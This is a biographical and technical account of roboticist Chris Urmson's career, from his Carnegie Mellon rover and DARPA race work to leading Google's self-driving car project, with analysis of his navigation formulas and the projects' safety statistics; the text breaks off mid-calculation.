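# Chris Urmson: career from Carnegie Mellon robotics to chief executive of Aurora

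## Engineering studies and doctoral research, 1994–2005

Chris Urmson, a Canadian roboticist born in Vancouver in 1976, has worked on self-driving vehicles since 2003. He is co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. He finished a degree in computer engineering at the University of Manitoba in 1998 and a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, in 2005. He was technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's teams in the robot races that DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, ran in 2004, 2005 and 2007. He joined Google's self-driving car project in 2009, later led it, and left in 2016. He co-founded Aurora in 2017, according to the company's biography of him, *Chris Urmson*.

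### How a vehicle drives itself

A self-driving vehicle repeats the same cycle, usually several times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings. One of the most useful is lidar, which measures distance by timing or comparing reflected laser light, and cameras and radar often work alongside it. Satellite positioning, combined with instruments that register turning and acceleration, gives the vehicle's location and heading. Software turns all these measurements into a model of the ground ahead, often a grid in which each cell has a difficulty score, low for smooth dirt and very high for a boulder. A planning program searches the grid for a path with a low total score. A controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, compares the vehicle's actual motion with the commands, and corrects the difference.

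An autonomous vehicle can get some of the information it needs from a prior map, made of the route or terrain before the drive. The rest has to come from within its sensing horizon, the distance at which its sensors can reliably detect an obstacle. Urmson's doctoral thesis, *Navigation Regimes for Off-Road Autonomy* (2005), asked how much a good map can make up for a short horizon.

A driver assistance system steers or brakes while a human stays responsible for watching the road. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test vehicle and takes over when the system errs. A driverless vehicle has no one inside who is responsible for driving, though an observer may ride along.

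### From Manitoba to Carnegie Mellon

Urmson had first chosen the University of Toronto but switched to Manitoba in July 1994 because his girlfriend Jennifer, now his wife, was going there, according to *Driven*, a profile by Index Ventures, an Aurora investor. Biographies differ slightly on the degree he earned. Elevate Festival's *Chris Urmson* lists a BEng. The university's news site, UM Today, probably the more reliable source, lists a BSc in computer engineering with distinction in *Computer engineering alumnus, Chris Urmson, helps Google’s Self-Driving Cars see the road* (2016).

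Urmson told Index Ventures that a poster of a legged robot climbing out of an active volcano drew him to Pittsburgh. He applied to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute without much expectation of getting in, and arrived in 1998. The robot was probably Dante II. In his thesis, Urmson thanks a "David" whose robot brought him to the university, presumably David Wettergreen, who co-wrote the technical account of Dante II.

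His advisers were William "Red" Whittaker and Reid Simmons. Urmson said that Simmons sharpened his critical thinking and that Whittaker talked with him for hours about life, career and research. Siebel Scholars, a graduate scholarship programme, lists him in its computer science class of 2005. A seminar biography from the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute also lists technology awards from Boeing Phantom Works and the contractor SAIC.

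### Nomad, Skyworker and Hyperion

Before he worked on road vehicles, Urmson worked on the arm of Nomad, a rover that searched for meteorites on the ice at Elephant Moraine in Antarctica in January 2000. The rover was metres long, but it had to place a spectrometer, an instrument that identifies minerals from light, on a rock centimetres across. *A Sensor Arm for Robotic Antarctic Meteorite Search* (Urmson, Shamah and colleagues, 2001) describes a solution built from off-the-shelf parts. Image software separated the rock from its background, and camera images guided the arm towards it.

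They credit Nomad with classifying five meteorites on its own. SpaceNews reported that the project manager counted seven, six of which Nomad had classified correctly and one of which it had mistaken for ordinary rock. But the outside expert who collected the seven specimens was satisfied that only five were meteorites, and wanted more study of the other two. The trial showed that Nomad could find, reach and classify meteorites in the field, but there were too few rocks to give much idea of its error rate.

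Skyworker was a more speculative machine, designed for orbiting solar power stations that did not exist. NASA funded the project. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Skyworker* project page, a team of robots would walk over the enormous stations, assembling and repairing them beyond the reach of astronaut crews. *Skyworker* (Staritz, Skaff and colleagues, 2001), which Urmson co-authored, presented a prototype that could walk on the structure it was building. In his thesis, Urmson calls the project his "first taste of technical leadership".

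Hyperion mattered most for what came later. It was a 156 kg solar-powered rover that ran on about 200 watts and moved at up to 0.3 m/s, well below walking pace. Its solar panel was nearly upright and fixed in place. In the polar summer the sun circles the sky without setting, so a robot can keep such a panel facing the sun all day by driving a suitable loop at the right pace. The team called this sun-synchronous navigation and hoped it would let rovers explore other planets for months.

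A mission planner worked out the loop, and navigation software steered Hyperion from one waypoint to the next. *Stereo Vision Based Navigation for Sun-Synchronous Exploration* (Urmson, Dias and Simmons, 2002) describes this software, which measured distances with two cameras 20 cm apart. For each rover-sized patch of ground, it scored slope, roughness and the presence of steps, and kept the worst of the three scores. It then assigned a penalty to each possible steering arc in a set, added the estimated penalty for the remaining route, and chose the arc with the lowest total. Hyperion drove part of that arc before the cycle repeated, one and a half times a second.

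The software treated ground the cameras had not covered as passable. As a safeguard, a laser scanner swept the ground just ahead and halted the rover if something was in the way. This arrangement reduced false alarms from distant, inaccurate measurements, and Hyperion moved slowly enough that stopping late did no harm.

The team took Hyperion to Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic in July 2001. *First Experiment in Sun-Synchronous Exploration* (Wettergreen, Dias and colleagues, 2002) reports that the rover covered 6.1 km on its first 24-hour circuit, 90% of it autonomously, and returned to its starting point with full batteries. Operators steered the rest by remote control, mostly for brief spells when the software found no way forward or the laser stopped the rover. The second circuit, of 9.1 km, went worse. Communication failures put Hyperion three hours behind schedule, after which its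 panel pointed the wrong way and the sun shone straight into its cameras. Operators guided half the route, and someone had to free the steering axle by hand, but Hyperion still finished with full batteries.

Urmson gives the routes' average heading error as 21° in terrain where about 7% of the ground was impassable, which works out to roughly 7% more distance than a straight line. The same chapter's summary gives 5° without explaining the difference. The 21° figure is safer to use because its test conditions are stated.

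When Urmson was testing in Chile's Atacama Desert in 2003, Hyperion drove too close to small dead ends and could not steer out of them. Its cameras gave useful data only from two to seven metres ahead, a range its builders had chosen for mechanical convenience. That range had been enough in the Arctic but was too short for the Atacama, and nobody had a way to calculate beforehand what range would be enough.

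### Three regimes

In his thesis, Urmson tried to extend that calculation to much higher speeds. He divided off-road driving into three regimes according to how the necessary sensing horizon changes with speed.

At very low speed, a robot can stop almost at once; Hyperion needed less than 5 cm. It has to look further ahead only to avoid wasteful detours, so its sensing horizon depends on the terrain, not its speed. This is the efficiency-limited regime. When the stopping distance exceeds that fixed horizon, the robot enters the stop-limited regime and must detect obstacles at least one stopping distance away. Most earlier work on moderate- and high-speed off-road robots fell in this regime, because roboticists generally held that a robot must always be able to stop for anything its sensors detect. Urmson proposed dropping that rule at high speed and steering around obstacles instead. In this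 swerve-limited regime, the horizon grows only in proportion to speed.

The argument rests on the formulas in his fourth chapter. Stopping distance is

d = t·v + v² / (2μg)

where v is speed, t the delay before the brakes act, μ the friction between tyre and ground, and g gravity. With his values of half a second and μ = 0.5, a vehicle needs about 15 m to stop from 10 m/s and about 51 m from 20 m/s. The squared term takes over quickly.

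Swerving has no formula as simple. Urmson modelled the vehicle as a bicycle moving at constant speed, with steering that turns at a fixed maximum rate, k. Its heading after time t is ψ = ½·v·k·t², and integrating v·cos ψ and v·sin ψ over time gives the forward and sideways distances. Curvature, the inverse of the turning radius, is limited because the tyres slide above μg/v² and the vehicle rolls over above (T/2h)·g/v², where T is the width between the wheels and h is the height of the centre of gravity. On dirt, sliding usually comes first. Urmson calculated that for sideways shifts of one to ten metres, distance rose almost linearly with speed.

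A simplified example, with round numbers that are not Urmson's, shows why. Suppose a vehicle can accelerate at 5 m/s², either braking or sideways, with no reaction delay. Stopping takes v²/(2 × 5), which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. To move 2 m sideways, the vehicle accelerates sideways for the first metre and cancels that motion over the second. This takes about 1.26 seconds at any speed, so the vehicle covers about 13 m at 10 m/s and 25 m at 20 m/s. Swerving therefore needs less room than braking only above about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h), or above about 28 m/s if the vehicle has to move 10 m sideways.

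Urmson cautions that swerving is safe only if something is known about the ground beside the path. A prior map must be good enough to limit how far the robot might have to swerve and to confirm that the corridor is wide enough. In his example, a robot with a 30 m horizon can drive at 24 m/s if its maps are good enough to ensure that it will never have to shift more than 3 m. If that limit is 10 m, swerving gives no advantage and the robot must keep to 15 m/s.

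Buying longer-range sensors is not enough, because errors grow faster than range. For a pair of cameras, the error in measured distance rises with the square of the distance. Lidar avoids that problem, but when the sensor tilts slightly, the spot where its beam meets the ground shifts by about R²Δθ/h, where R is the range, Δθ the tilt in radians and h here the sensor's height. At a height of 2 m, a tilt of a tenth of a degree moves the spot 35 cm at a range of 20 m, and 1.4 m at 40 m. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the error at that distance grows with the fourth power of speed. For a lidar held steady to within a twentieth of a degree, Urmson calculated a top speed of 13.75 m/s if the robot must be able to stop, and 25 m/s if it only needs to swerve by 2 m.

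Part of that gap comes from the reaction times Urmson assumed, which were half a second for braking and a tenth of a second in his swerve curves. At 20 m/s, the difference adds 8 m to the braking distance. The comparison is less uneven than this implies, because the swerve model accounts separately for slow steering. Braking distance also grows with the square of speed while swerving distance grows linearly, so swerving would eventually take less room even with equal reaction times. But the speed at which that happens is less certain than the figures suggest.

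### How far the evidence goes

Urmson used simulation to study the efficiency-limited regime. He turned six elevation maps of the Mojave Desert into cost grids, added 180 artificial terrains, and ran a simulated robot across them with different sensing horizons and with prior maps at different resolutions. Longer horizons helped a great deal at first and then hardly at all. Even a coarse map was much better than none. Maps that recorded the average cost of each area worked better than those that recorded the lowest cost, which led the robot into dead ends. The simulated robot was a point with perfect sensors and no momentum, so the results give a best case for slow machines. Urmson could not explain the shape of the curve relating horizon length to performance. He also had no method for predicting where it would flatten on new terrain, so a team preparing for another expedition like the one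 in the Atacama would still have had to run its own simulations.

Urmson's field evidence came from Hyperion, at the slow end, and Sandstorm, the Humvee that Carnegie Mellon converted for the 2004 DARPA race, at the fast end. Neither represented the stop-limited regime. He took desert runs of tens of kilometres at averages above 12 m/s, with a lidar effective to about 25 m, as proof that swerve-limited driving is viable. His own stopping formula allows about 13 m/s at that range, so the averages are near the stopping limit, and only the faster stretches and faster runs clearly exceed it. Completing a run is also weak evidence about swerving unless something large was in the way.

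For the formulas, he assumed flat ground, rigid suspension, constant speed during a swerve and an accurate map. He conceded that a robot would probably crash if it met a larger obstacle than its map allowed for, and compared this to the risk people accept on a highway when they trust that the road continues around the bend.

Urmson's own analysis leaves out other traffic, and nothing in it moves except the robot. In his review of earlier work, he noted that city driving requires tracking the position and intent of vehicles and pedestrians, and that robots had had few if any successes at it. Unlike a boulder, an oncoming car keeps moving while the robot steers around it, and on a road the ground beside the robot's path may be the lane that car is driving in.

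## The DARPA races and the Carnegie Mellon faculty, 2003–2009

By 2002, more than a decade of military-funded research had produced only a few slow, clumsy self-driving vehicles, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) reported that some stopped at shallow puddles and tall weeds because their software classed both as barriers. Congress wanted a third of US military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Few people expected the existing programmes to meet that target, so DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose self-driving vehicle could cross the Mojave Desert fastest. DARPA (2014) explains that it eventually hoped to take people out of dangerous work such as supply convoys.

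The race was also a cheap way for DARPA to get research done. The agency's director, Tony Tether, put the cost of staging it at about $13 million and guessed that the entrants' work was worth four or five times as much.

A vehicle had to pass qualifying tests and then finish a 142-mile (229 km) course in under ten hours, with nobody aboard or steering remotely. Teams received the course a few hours before the start, as a list of waypoints and the width of the corridor between them. Urmson told the podcaster Lex Fridman that DARPA could have drawn a corridor a kilometre wide across rocks and scrub and left the robots to find a way through. Instead, the route mostly followed existing trails.

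### Sandstorm, 2004

Soon after DARPA announced the race in February 2003, Urmson suggested entering, and Whittaker immediately refused. Index Ventures reports that a few weeks later Whittaker flew to Chile, where Urmson was testing Hyperion, said he had changed his mind and asked whether Urmson would join him. Entering put Carnegie Mellon's reputation at risk, and Urmson recalled in a 2010 Carnegie Mellon University article that the consensus among roboticists had been that the race was "too hard". Whittaker led the team, and Urmson, still a doctoral student, became its technical director.

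They fitted a 1986 Humvee, named Sandstorm, with several lidars, a radar, stereo cameras and satellite positioning so it could drive itself. On 13 March 2004 it started first, reached 40 mph (64 km/h) and led for about seven miles. Then, on the winding road up Daggett Ridge, it smashed through a series of fence posts, rounded a corner and got stuck on a bank of earth, where it spun its wheels until they smoked. Officials triggered the emergency stop, and the sudden braking snapped the half shafts, which carry power to the wheels.

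Sandstorm went farthest, covering 7.5 miles, or about 5% of the course, and DARPA kept the prize. DARPA counts 15 starters, while Scientific American counts 13 because two teams withdrew just before the start. Sandstorm's first place is weak evidence of its quality, since a single obstacle could end a run. The vehicle that went third farthest, a pickup truck, stopped when a football-sized rock lodged under a front wheel and its software didn't apply enough throttle to climb over it.

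### Two vehicles in 2005

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles (212 km) of desert in southern Nevada. Of the 195 teams that entered, 23 reached the race. According to Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder*, five vehicles finished, four of them in under seven and a half hours, surprising veteran roboticists who had expected years of failure.

Carnegie Mellon entered Sandstorm again, along with a second vehicle, H1ghlander. Urmson was first author of the team's technical account, *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* (2006). Before the start, people used maps and aerial imagery to refine DARPA's route and plan speeds along it. Onboard lidar and radar detected obstacles, and software adjusted the planned path to avoid them while the vehicles drove at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). The vehicles had covered more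 than 3,500 km of desert in testing.

This was the approach from Urmson's thesis, which used mapping to gain speed. He later told Fridman that detailed mapping "unlocked" the desert races. Models with a resolution of about ten centimetres let the team make assumptions about the ground ahead, so the vehicle had less to work out for itself at speed.

Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, with Sandstorm second and H1ghlander third, both minutes behind. Sebastian Thrun, formerly of Carnegie Mellon, led the Stanford team, which relied less on hand-prepared routes and more on machine learning than Carnegie Mellon did. Stanley's software used laser readings close to the car to learn what drivable ground looked like, then searched camera images for similar ground further ahead. Mapping may have made the race manageable for Carnegie Mellon, but Stanford had found another way to compensate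 for short sensing range.

Whittaker thought his vehicles should have won easily. Christina Koshzow, in an article for Carnegie Mellon about the 2007 race, blames a "problematic fuel line" for slowing H1ghlander, the team's favourite. The diagnosis is weak because the article gives no engineering detail. An engine fault would explain why H1ghlander finished behind its older teammate, Sandstorm, but not why Sandstorm also lost to Stanley. Keeping a car running properly for seven hours was also part of what the race tested. Both methods plainly worked, but one run each and a gap of minutes are too little evidence to rank them.

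### Boss and moving traffic

DARPA's third race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic, which Urmson had left out of his thesis. Vehicles had to follow California's driving rules on the streets of a former air base in Victorville, alongside the other robots and about 50 cars that people drove for DARPA. Of the 89 teams that registered, 36 went to the qualifying event and 11 reached the final in November 2007.

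Carnegie Mellon's entry was Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe built with General Motors, Caterpillar, Continental and Intel under the team name Tartan Racing. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes the car in detail. The team relied mainly on lidar and radar, partly because it had experience with them. It also judged that direct measurements of distance and speed mattered more in this race than camera images, which hold more information but are harder to interpret.

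Boss again relied heavily on a map prepared in advance. Team members traced the shape of the roads from aerial photographs, and downward-pointing lasers detected painted lane markings so that software could correct Boss's position on the map. In one test they covered the satellite antennas with aluminium caps, and Boss stayed in its lane for more than 5.7 km while its positioning unit drifted by up to 2.5 m. In the final, the positioning error exceeded half a metre for more than 16 minutes, and without the correction Boss would probably have spent part of the race in the wrong lane or off the road.

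To follow other vehicles, the software kept a list of tracked objects. It modelled each one as a fixed-size box that steered like a car, or as a point when the data were too poor for that. An object was labelled "observed moving" after about 0.4 seconds of motion and kept that label until it had been still for about ten seconds, so the software did not treat a car pausing at a junction as part of the static surroundings. On roads, the software predicted that vehicles would follow their lanes, and it kept several predictions wherever a driver had a choice of lane.

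Boss treated anything that had recently moved in a lane or a parking lot as a vehicle, and nothing else. The team admits that Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

### Three layers of planning

The top layer, mission planning, chose the streets. It stored the road network as a graph and gave each link a cost based on expected time, distance and complexity. It worked out the best route to the next checkpoint from every waypoint in the network, so if Boss missed a turn, the new route was already there. A blocked road received an extra cost

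c = p · 2^(−a/h)

where p is the starting penalty, a the time since Boss last observed the blockage, and h the time the penalty takes to halve. As the penalty shrank, the road became worth trying again. The drawback was that Boss could waste time on repeated visits to a road that never reopened.

The behavioural layer made driving decisions, such as when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a stop sign. Because the software tracked vehicles only intermittently, the team switched from following individual cars through a junction to monitoring the places where cars stop. Each stop line had a zone reaching three metres back along the lane. The software recorded when a vehicle's front bumper first entered each zone and gave vehicles precedence in that order, with a half-second adjustment that favoured cars on the right when two arrived almost together.

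Crossing moving traffic needed a gap of at least

T_required = T_action + T_delay + T_spacing

where T_action is the time Boss needs to clear the junction from a standstill, T_delay is the longest lag in its own system, and T_spacing is a margin between vehicles. For a merge, the software replaced T_action with the time needed to reach the speed of the traffic, if that was longer. It then estimated when each approaching car would arrive, adding one standard deviation to the car's measured speed to be safe. Boss could go only after every lane had been clear for a full second.

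As an illustration, with numbers that are not the team's, suppose the crossing takes 4 seconds, the delay is half a second, the margin is 1 second and a car is approaching at 13 m/s (47 km/h). The car must then be at least 72 m away, just beyond the 70 m maximum range of the spinning lidar on Boss's roof. The team had mounted a longer-range lidar and a radar on a swivelling pod above each front door, and software aimed the pods at oncoming traffic.

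Motion planning, the lowest layer, produced the path. On a road, it picked several points a fixed distance ahead, some on the centre line of the lane and some to either side, and computed two paths to each, one gentle and one sharp. It scored the paths for smoothness, closeness to obstacles and distance from the centre line, and Boss drove the best one. In parking lots, which have no centre line, the planner searched backwards from the parking space through combinations of position, heading and speed, found a usable route quickly and improved it while time allowed.

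All three layers could fail, and the team put a lot of effort into recovering from failures. If Boss was stuck in a lane, the software first set a goal 20 m ahead, then others further on, up to about 40 m. If none worked, Boss backed up 10 m to get a different view and tried again. After that, it could make a U-turn. The team had similar routines for junctions and parking lots, with names such as "jimmy", "shake" and "bake". As a last resort, if Boss had moved less than a metre in five minutes, the software picked a nearby goal more or less at random.

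### What went wrong

These routines proved useful during qualifying. On one course, the team had drawn some lanes incorrectly on its map, so the software predicted that other cars were about to enter Boss's lane. Boss stopped for about 20 seconds, then crossed the centre line before resuming normal driving. On another, Boss put two wheels on a curb during a U-turn and raised a cloud of dust as it came off. The software recorded the dust as an obstacle in a blind spot, and because it never cleared obstacles from blind spots, Boss moved back and forth for about a minute before it got free. On a third, a bug put a recovery goal 30 m behind Boss, which reversed until DARPA paused it.

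Boss still qualified first, which gave it the starting position closest to a giant television screen. Radio interference from the screen blocked Boss's satellite signals, and the other ten vehicles left while it sat still. The delay did not count against Boss's time because it had not crossed the starting line.

Boss's worst moment in the final came when it passed an oncoming robot that partly hid the car following it. For an instant, Boss's software misjudged a vehicle's angle, as if it were turning into Boss's lane. The road had barely any room to spare, and Boss braked and swerved very close to a concrete wall. DARPA happened to pause the whole course at that moment, which left Boss too close to the wall for its planner to find a safe way out. Boss turned its wheels almost on the spot for about a minute, until its estimated position shifted sideways by about 2 cm, just enough for the planner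 to find a way out. Urmson's thesis had warned about this risk of swerving.

Later, a bug kept a car in the planner's list of obstacles after the car had driven away, so Boss waited even though the road ahead was empty, then made a U-turn and drove an extra 2.7 km.

Boss finished in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds, about 19 minutes faster than Stanford's Junior and 26 minutes faster than Virginia Tech's Odin. Junior crossed the line first but had started more than 20 minutes before Boss. Six vehicles completed the 85 km course, three of them without human help. DARPA scored driving behaviour as well as time, and Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million prize. Urmson and colleagues call the recovery system a key reason for the win, and *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009), a later article on Boss, gives much the same explanation. This is plausible because speed limits held Boss back for most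 of the course, so the time it lost when stuck mattered more than how fast it could drive.

The result is good evidence that a vehicle could drive itself among other vehicles for four hours, which nobody had demonstrated on that scale. It is a rougher comparison of the robots, because each met different traffic. It is hardly evidence of safety on public roads. Even if all eleven finalists had finished, they would have driven 935 km between them, too little to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 km. Urmson made the same point to Fridman, saying that Boss only had to work for 60 miles and that he now wanted vehicles that could go half a million.

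The course was also easier to drive than a city. Berger and Rumpe, who had led another finalist team, point out in *Autonomous Driving-5 Years after the Urban Challenge* (2014) that DARPA excluded pedestrians and cyclists and did not require vehicles to detect traffic lights or signs.

Boss drove more than 3,000 km by itself over 16 months of development (Koshzow's "tens of thousands of miles" looks like an exaggeration), and the team tested it against a playbook of more than 250 driving situations. Long runs exposed a 2 mm gash in a wire that could cut all power to the vehicle. But the team concluded that it is too easy to "teach to the test", producing a vehicle that passes every listed situation and fails in an unlisted one. It added sessions in which people drove however they liked near Boss, but said that even these could not guarantee that the system was correct and that it knew of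 no formal method that could.

### Urmson's share of the work

Whittaker led the Carnegie Mellon teams in all three races. Urmson led the technical work, as technical director for the desert races and director of technology for the Urban Challenge, where the team numbered about 50. In 2010 the university said he "played key roles". The 2006 paper lists him at the contractor SAIC, so he was apparently not on the university's payroll for at least part of the period.

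Urmson shares credit for Boss with many others. The Boss paper has 42 authors, 31 of them at Carnegie Mellon, including Drew Bagnell, who later co-founded Aurora with him. Urmson's name comes first, as one would expect of the technical leader, but the others are listed by institution in roughly alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who built what. His contribution is clearest in the tracking of other vehicles, on which he co-wrote three 2008 conference papers with Michael Darms of Continental and Paul Rybski of Carnegie Mellon.

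Urmson told Fridman that he took from Whittaker a willingness to attempt very hard things and to give students real responsibility, as Whittaker had done with him.

### Mining trucks and a faculty post

After the races, Urmson worked at Carnegie Mellon with Caterpillar, which had sponsored Boss and supplied two of the paper's authors. They worked on automating mining trucks, which he described as "dump trucks the size of your house". Index Ventures says this lasted a couple of years, but the faculty offer that followed came only about a year after the Urban Challenge, so the work may have overlapped with the race.

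In late 2008, Carnegie Mellon offered Urmson the chance to become a professor, which he had wanted since he settled on engineering. A few weeks after he and Jennifer bought a house in Pittsburgh and chose bedroom furniture for their two sons, Thrun called him from Google.

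## Google's self-driving car project, 2009–2016

Thrun had moved to Google, where he helped develop Street View, the company's street-level photographic map. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wanted him to run a secret self-driving car project, and Thrun asked Urmson to lead it with him. Urmson told Index Ventures that this was one of the hardest decisions of his life, since it meant giving up his research grants and leaving friends. He took leave from Carnegie Mellon. At his next lecture there, an introduction for new faculty, he announced that he was going to Google and couldn't say what he would be working on. He started in early 2009, aged 32, and formally left the university in 2011.

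At Carnegie Mellon, Urmson had scrimped to buy a student a graphics card, but within a month of his arrival at Google, the team was running computing jobs on 10,000 machines.

### The first 100,000 miles

To help decide whether the idea deserved more money, Page and Brin gave the team two goals. One was to drive 100,000 miles (about 161,000 km) on public roads. The other was to drive 1,000 miles of roads chosen for their difficulty, such as those around Tiburon, north of San Francisco, where traffic in both directions shares a single lane, and Page Mill Road, a narrow, winding climb popular with cyclists. The team had two years and met both goals within 18 months.

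Urmson remembered the goals slightly differently in his 2016 farewell post, which Highways Magazine reprinted. In his account, the 100,000-mile goal included "interesting" roads, such as the twisting highway from Santa Cruz to San Luis Obispo. The cars were modified Toyota Priuses. The first trips were rough, and one early lesson was to slow down before a turn.

The first goal alone was more than 150 times the combined distance the eleven Urban Challenge finalists would have driven if all had finished. But a safety driver sat at the wheel throughout, so the total measures distance driven with human help. The difficult routes were a better test of whether the software could handle awkward roads at all, but a team can map and practise a route it knows in advance. Urmson's team had worried about this "teach to the test" problem with Boss.

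### Director, then chief technical officer

Accounts disagree about when Urmson took charge. According to WHYY's *Exec who helped steer Google's self-driving cars steps down*, Google hired him in 2009 to direct the project. But Thrun was its first head, and Digital Trends' *Google's Self-Driving Car CTO is Leaving the Company* says Urmson succeeded him in 2013. Urmson told the US Senate in 2016 that he had led the "technical development" since 2009, so Thrun probably ran the project until 2013 while Urmson led its engineering.

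In September 2015 Google hired John Krafcik, a former head of Hyundai's American business, as the project's first chief executive. Korosec (2015), in *Google hires TrueCar president to head self-driving car project*, took this as a sign that Google wanted to turn an experiment into a business. Urmson, who had run the whole project, now worked under Krafcik. He stayed to lead technical development and became chief technical officer, though his Senate testimony six months later still listed him as director.

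### The case for removing the driver

Google's early self-driving cars still had a place for a driver. From 2011 to 2013 the team concentrated on highways. An employee drove to the freeway, switched the system on and supervised it until the exit. Google then lent cars to employees from outside the project, gave them two hours of training and told them to pay attention at all times, because the system could still fail.

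People who tried the self-driving car loved it, and one Porsche owner who had called the idea stupid came to want everyone to have one. But they also stopped watching the road. In his 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson described a man who noticed that his phone was low on battery while travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h). The man turned round to get a laptop out of his bag, then again to get the cable, and plugged the phone into the laptop. Urmson concluded that the better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver becomes.

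Urmson said in the talk that 100 employees took part in the trial in 2013, but *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016) reports that he gave the number as 140 at a conference. *Google car project loses leaders*, a Bloomberg article in the Daily Herald, dates the trial to 2012. The trial is good evidence that ordinary people will stop paying attention even after agreeing to stay attentive. It is little help in estimating how many will, or how often, because Urmson gave anecdotes and no rates.

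*Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google* (2016) cites research by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 500 m in that time. Seventeen seconds was the slowest response, but most emergencies leave far less time than even a quick response needs.

Urmson next argued that no adjustment of a cheaper driver assistance system could make its braking good enough for a self-driving car. A system can brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should, and for a given set of sensors, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A driver assistance system has to keep false alarms extremely rare, because nobody would buy a car that stops at random. As a result, it perhaps catches half of the accidents that the driver would have missed, which is fine while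 a person is driving. A self-driving car has to catch nearly all of them without more false alarms, and that requires better sensors and software.

If a pedestrian at the kerb might be about to step out, a self-driving car can also slow down and check again before deciding what to do, because it already controls its own speed. The assistance system can't slam on the brakes on a guess.

The weakest argument in Urmson's talk rests on its most striking number. He said that human drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, and that an assistance system has to do the right thing roughly that often. A self-driving car makes about ten decisions a second, or 1,000 a mile, which comes to 100 million over the same distance. He compared the gap to the one between his running speed and the speed of light. But the 100 million figure measures how often the software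 runs rather than how hard it is to drive. An automatic brake also checks the road many times a second, and has to decide each time not to brake. Two decisions a tenth of a second apart are also nearly the same, and the car can often correct the first with the second.

In 2014 Google announced a small prototype designed to have no steering wheel or pedals, with a foam-padded front and backup systems for braking, steering and computing. Google's cars navigated much as Boss had, with the help of a prior map, but their software also had to deal with cyclists, pedestrians, traffic lights and police hand signals. The cars shared what they recorded, so the software could learn from hundreds of thousands of examples how people on the road tend to move. They still met new situations, and in Mountain View one car slowed down for a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the road.

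By March 2016 the fleet had 33 prototypes and 23 Lexus SUVs, all with test drivers aboard. The prototypes had removable controls so that the drivers could take over. Urmson asked the Senate to let the Secretary of Transportation approve designs like the prototype's, because federal rules still required equipment such as a rear-view mirror. He objected to California's draft rules, which excluded fully self-driving cars, and to the differing laws that states were passing. Senators at the hearing raised cybersecurity, privacy and safety certification as obstacles, according to Government Technology's *Cybersecurity, Privacy and Safety Among Self-Driving Car Concerns Raised During Senate Hearing*.

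### The case for going step by step

Urmson's own figures are a good argument for the gradual route. He put US road deaths at 33,000 a year and said that brakes which halved accidents would save about 17,000 of those lives. Self-driving cars that never crashed would have to do half of all American driving to save as many. Saving 17,000 lives would require the brakes on nearly every car. That would take many years, but carmakers could start straight away, while Google had only 56 self-driving cars.

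Partial automation also had a commercial case. By the summer of 2016, Tesla had sold more than 70,000 cars with partly automated features, which brought in money and recorded far more driving data than a test fleet could. People who had worked on Google's project told Bloomberg that it had lost its head start to rivals with more modest aims. A system that only has to handle highways is also easier to finish and test.

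Urmson agreed that driver assistance had value. He said after the TED talk that it could save many lives in the meantime, and he later told Lex Fridman that an automatic braking system that caught half of drivers' misses would be as big an advance as seat belts. But he denied that driver assistance would develop into a self-driving car. He argued that once a braking system works half the time, the sensible next step is to make it cheaper so that more cars have it, which saves lives but does nothing about the other half of the misses. His argument is a forecast about what carmakers will find worth paying for, and a company determined to both cut the price and improve the system could prove it wrong.

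Urmson's worry about driver attention looks well founded for driver-assistance systems that steer and brake for long stretches but still need a person to step in. It doesn't extend to emergency braking, which gives drivers no reason to stop watching the road. A fatal crash in May 2016 drew scrutiny to Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes for long stretches, although one crash can't show whether cars with such systems are more dangerous than ordinary ones.

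### Crashes and takeovers

Urmson told the Senate that the cars had driven more than 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 17 minor crashes, the vast majority caused by other people's inattention. That rate, about one crash every 82,000 miles, isn't comparable to his figure of one human error every 100,000 miles, because Google counted every bump, whoever caused it, and ordinary drivers don't report most of theirs.

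The count also omits some incidents. People familiar with the project later described a 2011 freeway test in which a Prius failed to make room for a merging Toyota Camry, which then spun across the road into the median. The Prius did not touch the Camry, and Google maintained that its car had not caused the accident.

On 14 February 2016, a month before the hearing, a Google Lexus in Mountain View was steering around some sandbags at about 2 mph when it hit the side of a public bus travelling at about 15 mph. The software and the safety driver had both predicted that the bus would give way, and the driver didn't intervene. No one was injured. Unlike in earlier crashes, Google accepted some of the responsibility, and it changed its software to treat large vehicles as less likely to give way. Inverse called the crash the first fender bender involving one of Google's self-driving cars, which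 can't be right if there had been 17 crashes. Urmson's written testimony does not mention the collision with the bus.

California also made companies report disengagements, when the software hands back control or the safety driver takes over for safety. Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 in about 424,000 miles. In 69 of them, the driver had stepped in unprompted. Google replayed those in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 cases, or about once every 33,000 miles, though in some cases only a traffic cone. That rate is still probably the most informative number of the period, because it is an estimate of what the cars would have done without a safety driver.

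The fleet had reached about 1.8 million miles when Urmson left, without a death. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2016, and the rate was much the same in 2024. Over the fleet's distance, ordinary driving would therefore produce

1,800,000 × 1.2 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.02 deaths

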